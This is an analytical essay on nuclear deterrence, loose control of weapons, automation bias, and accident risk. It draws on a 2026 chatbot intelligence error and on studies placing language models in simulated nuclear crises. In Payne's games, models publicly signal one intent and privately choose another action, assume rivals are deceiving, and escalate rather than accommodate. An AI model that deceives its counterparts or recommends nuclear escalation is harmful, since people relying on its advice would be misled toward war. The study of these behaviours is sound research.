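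*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which made them look like any other. By the time officials examined the report more closely, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air.

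The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The remark about war is a judgement about what China would have done. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* makes the more modest claim that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

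There is no public evidence that Beijing knew about the danger at the time. The Chinese-language Global Times covered the story the next day in *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只……* (环球时报, 2026), which treats CNN's report as a revelation and notes that the ship's identity remains undisclosed. In the paper's English edition, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) also relies on CNN for the facts. China's defence ministry had warned in March that American military use of AI to "affect war decisions" could undermine ethical restraints (TRT World, *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). That warning was general and did not mention a ship.

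Chinese intelligence may have noticed the aircraft and kept quiet, but it would have seen preparations for a deliberate boarding and had no way to tell that a chatbot's mistake had caused them. The incident also created a risk of conflict without giving the United States any leverage. China could not have ended the danger by giving way, because the United States had made no demand and the ship could not hand over nuclear components it didn't have.

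Even if the United States had wanted to state the odds, it may not have been able to. CNN's sources described comparable past errors. Schuler adds that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. The Pentagon's published principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. A rival that relied on those principles would probably have underestimated the risk.

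Beijing can now take such errors into account, but it will not necessarily be more cautious around American forces. The experts Feng quotes called for cooperation on AI safety and better checking of intelligence. On Chinese social media, many users thought the US military was blaming AI for its own poor analysis. If people are this suspicious of an admission of machine error after a near miss, a government would find it even harder to persuade a rival that a deadly attack had been a mistake.

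AI can also make it harder for governments to judge each other's risks. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at the Hoover Institution, says that bad intelligence officers always left out the uncertainty in their data, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". A government would depend on similar reports to estimate how loosely a rival controls its weapons, so its leaders could receive a rough guess presented as a firm number.

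### Evidence from surveys and simulated crises

There is little direct evidence about how people judge these risks. In Schwartz and Horowitz's British surveys, automation changed MPs' choices but not their estimates of the risk. Respondents were told that the system was running, so the surveys measure how people react to a known risk and don't show whether a government would detect it.

Two studies from 2026 placed large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated nuclear crises. The results are better evidence about models that might advise leaders than about the leaders.

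| | Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence* | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three | Eight |
| Task | Two models play opposing leaders | One model recommends a course of action |
| Size | 21 games with 329 turns | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers |
| States | Invented superpowers | Real states in invented situations |
| Source of chance | Random accidents during play | Variation between identical runs |

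In Payne's games, each side publicly stated its intentions every turn and privately chose an action, which could differ from the statement. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side affected knew about the accident. Its opponent saw just the action, so it had to decide whether the other side had lied or lost control.

In its written reasoning, one model attributed a rival's mismatched signals to "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control" and added that "we should assume the former". An opponent that always assumes deception will miss the risk of lost control that Schelling wanted it to fear. Threats in these games led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

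The results count only weakly against Schelling's theory because there were few games, each ended with a winner, and the models had nothing real to lose. Khrushchev did withdraw his missiles from Cuba. But a government that used such a model to interpret a rival's behaviour might get advice that treated accidents as hostile acts.

Payne's games also show how poorly behaviour in one setting can predict behaviour in another. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no deadline and won six of the eight that had one. A rival that had observed it only in the games without a deadline would have thought it passive.

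Jensen and colleagues measured how often each model recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. The rate in their escalation scenarios ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Average behaviour could also mislead, because Google's Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%, but the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9%.

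The researchers asked each question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model's answer is thus partly a matter of chance, and five runs are too few to estimate the odds well. If a model avoids the nuclear options in all five runs, its true rate of choosing them for that question could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Thousands of runs would give accurate odds for that wording, but a real crisis would be different, and small changes matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

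These percentages also describe only recommendations, made from a menu of five options, that a person could reject, so they are not the odds of a nuclear war. Developers have since released newer models, so a rival that had studied these results would have to test again.

### Does ambiguity make leaders cautious?

A target that cannot calculate the risk may still be afraid of it. Kenneth Payne argues this in *AI Arms and Influence*, an earlier essay with the same title as the simulation study. His example is a self-driving test car with cartoon eyes that look at pedestrians. The car will always stop, and people who were sure of this would step into the road whenever they liked. The eyes make them a little less sure, so they wait.

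Payne then imagines a "Universal Schelling Machine" that can escalate a confrontation by itself. Since nobody fully understands how modern AI reaches its decisions, neither government could be sure what its own machine or its rival's would do, and Payne thinks this should make both more careful. But he acknowledges that the argument is limited, because once both governments have switched on their machines, the machines make the decisions, and they do not feel fear as people do.

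Ambiguity helps the threatener only if the target dislikes it. Suppose the target thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%. A leader who averages the two gives way, just as he would to a known risk of 8%. A leader who prepares for the worst also gives way. But one who badly wants to act may settle on 1% and defy the threat, and the overconfidence that Johnson describes makes this more likely.

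Fear of an unknown risk also fades if nothing happens. Suppose the target thinks that a machine's daily risk of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, an average of 1.05%. After 100 quiet days, it should think the lower figure much more likely, and its average falls to 0.34%. A roulette wheel with a known daily risk of 1.05% would be as frightening on day 101 as on day 1. A software update might make the target uncertain again, but only if the target heard about it.

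The threatener faces the same ambiguity. It may switch on a machine believing the risk is 5% when it is actually 50%, more than it can bear. A careful government might therefore refuse to use a machine whose odds it doesn't know, and a rival that expected such caution would doubt that the machine was on.

### Demonstrations, inspection and disclosure

A public test would show that the weapon can fire without a person's approval, but not how often it fires by mistake, and the owner could change the setting afterwards. Observers may also miss the significance of a test, as American intelligence did when the Soviets rehearsed Perimeter in 1984. A real accident would be more convincing, but it could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

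Inspection has similar limits. A rival's engineers could check whether a physical override had been removed, and restoring one overnight is harder than restoring a line of code. Reading the software might show them how to deceive or disable it, and Chinese training in counter-AI warfare gives the United States a good reason to refuse them access. Even with access, they would not find the failure rate in the code, and the builder may not know it either.

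Published test results are easier to provide but hard to check. Marine Insight describes Chinese researchers' tests of an AI system for coastguard ships. In one simulation, the system first estimated a 72% chance that a nearby vessel was just passing through. When three vessels approached in a wedge, it estimated a 68% chance of coordinated probing and ordered the use of a water cannon. The researchers reported no violations of the rules on weapons use, and the rate at which vessels came too close fell from 1.2% under an older system to 0.8%.

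A foreign navy can't tell whether real ships use this system, or whether it would behave the same way near a disputed reef. Even a perfect record proves little without many trials. With 100 simulations and no violations, the true violation rate could still be about 3%. The results also make the system look safe, so they do little to frighten a rival.

A costly signal, one that a bluffing government would be reluctant to send, is more believable than a statement. Spending on an autonomous fleet is visible and hard to recover, but it shows only that the government wants the fleet. Putting crewed ships among the machines is stronger evidence that the government is willing to run a risk, because a mistake could then kill its own sailors. A rival still cannot tell from either action how large the risk is.

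It is easiest to show a rival how to end the danger. A government could publish the boundaries of a zone in which its machines may fire, and keep the machines inside it. A rival would not know the odds of being fired on if it entered, but it would know that it could avoid the risk by staying out, as with a minefield. This works better for deterrence than for compellence, and it depends on the software recognising a ship that is trying to leave.

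Governments could also agree on ways to report technical failures during a crisis. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University whom Feng interviewed, thinks China and the United States could manage such risks without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, a trusted channel might have helped them explain the mistake. By making war less likely, the channel would also have made the boarding less useful to anyone hoping to gain leverage from the danger. But a government that wanted to use such a danger as a threat would also need a trusted channel, to assure its rival that giving way would end the danger.

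## What loose control and partial automation cost in accidents

A government that loosens control over its weapons to frighten a rival also runs some of the danger in years without a crisis, whatever the rival does. This risk accumulates even if it looks negligible in a single year. A 0.1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 4.9% chance over 50 years, and a 1% yearly chance becomes 39.5%.

### When looser control pays

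Looser control may still be worthwhile if it prevents attacks. It pays only if

(yearly fall in the chance of attack) × (harm of that attack) > (added yearly chance of nuclear war) × (harm of nuclear war)

Suppose nuclear war would be 20 times worse than the attack the threat is meant to deter, and looser control adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of nuclear war. Looser control is then worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by more than 4 percentage points. A state that expects one attack every 50 years faces a yearly chance of only 2%, so looser control would not be worthwhile even if it prevented every attack. The table shows the reduction needed in other cases.

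| Added yearly chance of nuclear war | War 20 times worse than the attack | War 100 times worse | War 1,000 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 points | 1 point | 10 points |
| 0.05% | 1 point | 5 points | 50 points |
| 0.2% | 4 points | 20 points | Impossible |
| 1% | 20 points | Impossible | Impossible |

The added chance of nuclear war from looser control is a net figure, because a conventional attack can itself lead to nuclear war. Suppose that under tight control a state faces a 6% yearly chance of conventional attack, and one attack in twenty turns nuclear. Its yearly chance of nuclear war is then 0.3%. Looser control doubles the chance that an attack turns nuclear and adds 0.2 percentage points from accidents. If it also cuts the chance of attack to 2%, the chance of nuclear war is 0.4%, a net increase of 0.1 points. Suppose each increase of 0.1 points is justified only if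 the chance of attack falls by at least 2 points. The 4-point fall is then more than enough. But if looser control cuts the chance of attack only to 5%, the chance of nuclear war rises to 0.7%. Justifying that increase would take an 8-point fall in the chance of attack, and the actual fall is 1 point.

In Schram's model, nuclear risk can let a defender manage with a smaller army. Nuclear escalation can happen only during a conventional war, so looser control does no harm if deterrence holds. If accidents can also happen in peacetime, the defender has to weigh the savings on its army against the risk of accidents.

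### Why safeguards fail

Much of the research on nuclear accidents builds on a theory that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. His encyclopedia entry on the theory, *Accidents, Normal*, traces such accidents to complexity, where a system's parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A system with both features will sooner or later have an accident that its safeguards cannot prevent. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may be rare.

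Three Mile Island had four failures at once. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could have handled each failure separately, but the combination produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

Perrow also describes a dilemma that applies to nuclear command. Failures that spread quickly have to be handled centrally, because only people at the top can see the whole system, but unexpected failures have to be handled locally, because only the people on the spot can work out what is going wrong. Perrow thinks it may be impossible to centralise and decentralise a system at the same time. If so, neither assertive nor delegative command can eliminate accidents.

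The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using classified records he had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, according to a Roanoke Times report that year. He added that the groups within a military organisation have their own interests, which can interfere with safety and with learning from mistakes. He summarises several incidents from the Cuban missile crisis in a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote with Kenneth Waltz.

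At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers and land-based missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, as already scheduled. Nobody considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. At Malmstrom in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them without anyone else's help. Someone later altered the evidence, and higher authorities did not find out. On October 28, air defence officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape.

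The rigging at Malmstrom was a real loss of central control during a crisis. But like the nuclear torpedo on the Soviet submarine B-59, it gave no leverage, because the other side did not know about it.

Adding safeguards can also create new dangers. The Strategic Air Command worried that if it lost contact with its warning radar at Thule, Greenland, it would not know whether the Soviets had attacked or a link had failed. The base had sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, but the command also kept a B-52 carrying thermonuclear weapons circling overhead. If the bomber had crashed and one of its weapons had exploded, the sensors would have detected the blast, and it would have looked like a Soviet attack. A B-52 did crash near Thule in January 1968, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion.

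In 2007, a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew believed were conventional. No one had checked them, because each person assumed that someone else would. Sagan, who recounts the incident in The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, calls this "the problem of redundancy problem".

According to high reliability theory, a rival school, training, learning from experience and a strong culture of safety can make hazardous systems very safe. Sagan compared both theories with his cases and thought Perrow's fitted better. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also think the reliability school's findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, but they would replace both theories with an approach based on systems engineering.

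Sagan's cases show that the risk was higher than officials admitted, but not how high. Andrew Bennett, in a volume edited by Scouras, counts thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation, but *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) notes that there is no known case of an accidental war. Perrow offers a reason why near misses may greatly outnumber disasters. American officials counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as the one at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Each time, the wind, the warning or the number of people nearby was different. Several other things must likewise go wrong before a nuclear near miss becomes a war, and nobody knows how many.

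### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed attempt to estimate how often the United States or Russia would mistakenly conclude that it was under attack and launch what it believed was a counterattack. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a disaster.

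Barrett and colleagues start their tree with false alarms, which they assume arrive at random. Between 1977 and 1983, the American warning system produced 43 to 255 alarms a year serious enough for a first conference of officers. Each year, either none or two of these led to a second, more serious conference. The third conference brings in the president, and none is known to have happened in the United States. Barrett and colleagues estimate how likely an alarm is to reach that level and how likely a leader is to launch. They use a computer to draw each input at random from a plausible range 10,000 times.

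A crisis makes false alarms more dangerous. According to Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, the American warning centre gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. During a crisis, tension could count as one of the two, so a single faulty sensor might be enough to produce that confidence. The centre might also treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

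The table gives the results. The last row converts each median into a 50-year figure.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war | If leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median over 50 years | 36% | 14% |

The range is so wide because the most important input is almost unknown. Barrett and colleagues know of only one case in which a warning system led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and Russia did not launch. For events that have never happened, the model starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjusts for the known cases. With one case and no launch, the average estimated chance of launch is one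 in three. If the real chance is one in a hundred, any part of the estimate that depends on this figure is more than thirty times too high.

Several other inputs are also doubtful, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The alarm data are decades old and American, and the model assumes that Russian systems behave similarly. Its estimate of how often crises occur relies heavily on the Cold War. On the other hand, it leaves out many ways a war could start by mistake. The absence of a war so far does little to narrow the estimate. They calculate that 37 years without one are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 8%. Extending the calculation to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6%.

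In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman warns that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to apply to deterrence. He roughly estimates the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, close to the median estimate of Barrett and colleagues. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman.

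The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one of the two countries kept its forces at a lower alert level half of the time, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.7% a year, so constant alert in that country adds about 0.2 percentage points. If the alert is meant to deter a conventional attack, and nuclear war would be 20 times worse than that attack, the alert has to lower the yearly chance of attack by 4 points to be worthwhile. If it is meant to deter a nuclear attack, the two harms are about equal and a reduction of 0.2 points is enough. Alert may not achieve even that reduction for a country with missile submarines, because an attacker would expect retaliation whether or not the other missiles were on alert.

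### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

There is little public evidence about partly automated nuclear systems, but some about air defences that people and computers run together.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and guided the ship's missiles, but people decided whether to fire. The captain, who was fighting Iranian boats at the time, had less than four minutes to decide. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian signal. But crew members told the captain it was a fighter coming down towards the ship. The system's design did not help, because the large screens did not show altitude and the crew had to read it from numbers on smaller displays.

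In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing three airmen. British investigators found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. The software also mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander then ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired.

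In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger.

| Case | What the machine contributed | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Correct data in a form that was hard to read | Misread the data and decided to fire |
| Tornado, 2003 | A wrong classification | Accepted it and fired |
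| F/A-18, 2003 | A wrong classification and an automatic launch | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode |
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | A false report of an attack | Rejected the report |

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which leads people to overlook evidence against it or to miss events it does not report. The Patriot cases fit this well. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The crew of the Vincennes, often cited as another example, would have done better to rely on the computer's data. They expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

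Automation bias can remove most of the benefit of a human veto. Suppose a warning system produces a serious false alarm once in ten years. If an officer who checks other evidence wrongly accepts one such alarm in a hundred, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%. If the officer has come to trust the machine and accepts one in ten, it is 1%. Over 50 years, the chance of disaster is 4.9% in the first case and 39.5% in the second, although the machine is the same and a person makes the final decision in both. An American analyst created a similar problem in 2026 by using a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, because the finished report looked like any other.

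Rare errors also add up when a system monitors a lot of harmless traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 war, so the two Patriot shootdowns amount to about one error in 20,000 flights. No nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so every attack alarm from a nuclear warning system so far has been false.

People make fatal mistakes without automation too. Perrow describes two American fighter pilots who shot down two helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials, in clear weather and after flying past to look at them. The British respondents in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey thought an automated nuclear system more likely to cause an accident than a human one, but *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on the same survey, leaves open whether they were right. Machines can also prevent accidents. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* argues that the most important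 job of early-warning satellites has been to reassure leaders that nobody was attacking them.

### The case for keeping some risk

In 1988 Paul Bracken published "Do we really want to eliminate the chance of accidental war?" in *Defense Analysis*. One reason not to eliminate it is the worry that "too much stability" might make a limited war look safe. Weiner (2023) observes that histories of the Cold War often credit the threat that left something to chance with preventing a direct war between the superpowers, and that this reasoning still dominates nuclear policy.

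Forces made slower and more tightly locked to eliminate the risk might fail to respond to a real attack, which is the other half of the always/never dilemma. Hellman considers the present risk far too high, but acknowledges that others think it acceptable and necessary, and fear that trying to reduce it would make things worse.

The historical argument is hard to test, since the Cold War happened only once and both sides also had large armies, alliances and forces able to retaliate deliberately. Waltz's defence of nuclear weapons suggests that loose control is unnecessary. Sagan quotes him as arguing that a state will not attack even if it believes "that there is only a possibility that its adversary will ...". If a possibility is enough, secure forces under tight control already provide it, and loosening control adds accidents but hardly any deterrence.

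In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Bracken wrote that the danger of accidental war was minimal in peacetime but considerable in a crisis, when both sides put their forces on alert. His chapter *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* extends the idea of tight coupling to the nuclear forces of both sides. If he is right, a rival can avoid most of the risk by not starting a crisis, which makes the case for residual risk more plausible.

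Barrett and colleagues see more danger in peacetime than Bracken does. In their main case, about half of the risk arises during calm periods. Crises occupy less than 0.2% of the time in their model, so a day of crisis is still hundreds of times as dangerous as a day of calm. The disagreement is over whether a leader would believe a false alarm when relations were good. The decision in 1995 not to launch supports Bracken, though one case is very little evidence.

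Even under Schelling's theory, peacetime accidents have no benefit. In November 1979 an exercise tape on a computer at the North American air defence command produced a false warning of a Soviet attack, and American forces took alert measures. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Soviet leaders heard about it and complained of "extreme danger". They were frightened, but no concession they made could have prevented the mistake. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable and that "human safeguards" would contain them. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that accidents lead to war through the decisions they trigger, and that governments should design their forces so that a false alarm does not set them off.

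The break-even rule also depends on whose harm counts. A war between the United States and Russia could reduce food production around the world for years, as Barrett and colleagues note, and people in countries that had no part in the dispute would go hungry without having agreed to the risk. Suppose a nuclear war would do 20 times as much harm to the state that loosens control as the attack it fears, and 80 times as much to everyone else. If loosening control adds 0.2 percentage points a year to the risk of war, the yearly chance of attack must fall by 4 points to break even when the state counts only its own losses, and by 20 points when it counts everyone's. Third countries may also benefit when deterrence prevents a war, and some allies ask for protection that depends on nuclear risk, but a government that leaves foreign deaths out of its calculation will accept more risk than it should.

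### Designs with less standing risk

A state that still wants to threaten its rival with a shared risk can try to keep only the part that depends on what the rival does.

| Design | How it reduces standing risk | What it costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Activation only in a crisis | The system cannot cause a war in calm years | A rival may strike before activation, or doubt that leaders will activate it |
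| Time limit | The danger ends even if leaders lose contact or forget | A rival can wait for it to expire |
| Reliable off switch | The danger ends when the rival complies | A rival may expect leaders to use it too early |
| Fail-safe reviews | Experts find and repair faults | Little, unless the rival concludes that nothing can go wrong |

If half of the accident risk from a permanently active system arises in calm periods, switching it on only in a crisis halves that risk. A system that added 0.2 points a year would add 0.1, and the chance of attack would have to fall by 2 points instead of 4 to offset it. Perimeter's designers did something similar by making the system depend on a preliminary command. The reduction is smaller if Bracken is right that peacetime accidents are very unlikely. Activation also adds risks, since a rival may mistake it for preparation for an attack, and a system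 that operators rarely use may have faults they have never seen.

Podvig has proposed that Russia and the United States keep their forces off alert most of the time without revealing when. An attacker could not pick a safe moment, so the forces should still deter a surprise attack. In a model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping both countries' forces off alert half of the time roughly halves the risk of inadvertent war. But a secret alert level does not help a country make its rival back down in a crisis, because the rival cannot see the danger rise.

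A time limit on the system works only if the total risk before it expires is high enough to make the target give way. In the simple model, that means a risk above 4.8%. If the daily risk is 1%, a three-day limit creates a total risk of only 3.0%, so the target waits it out. A five-day limit raises the total to 4.9%, which is just enough. Leaders could renew the system when it expired, but each renewal would be a new decision, and the target could again hope that they would lose their nerve.

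An off switch that sometimes fails also lowers the threatener's payoff. Suppose it fails one time in ten, and a system left running would carry a 20% risk of disaster. Even if the rival complies, a 2% risk remains, which cuts the threatener's average payoff in the earlier example from 7.0 to 4.9. But a perfect switch is easier to use too soon. If the rival thinks leaders are as likely as not to switch the system off before anything happens, the system has to carry about twice the risk to have the same effect. Leaders could limit this by publishing in advance what the rival must do before they will use the switch, although they could still break their word.

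Some changes reduce accidents while giving up almost no leverage. After a dropped socket led to the explosion of a Titan II missile in Arkansas in 1980, engineers won support for less sensitive explosives and for devices that keep a warhead from detonating in a fire or a fall. Some officers had resisted such devices because they feared losing readiness. Barrett and colleagues also estimate that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Each side would need to verify where the other's submarines were, and a submarine that secretly moved closer could make a surprise attack easier.

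James Cartwright and Vladimir Dvorkin, retired American and Russian generals, argued that giving up launch on warning would not weaken deterrence because both countries have forces that can survive a first strike (quoted in Common Dreams, 2015). Their argument applies to deterring a nuclear attack. A state that hoped to use the risk of a hurried launch as leverage in lesser disputes would lose that leverage.

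A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic check that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct such reviews with AI in mind. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. AI may undermine both assumptions, and it is entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support as well as command systems. A review that covered only the final launch decision would miss mistakes that reach a leader as apparently reliable information. Under Perrow's theory, a reviewer who responds to each fault by adding another safeguard may also make the system harder to understand.
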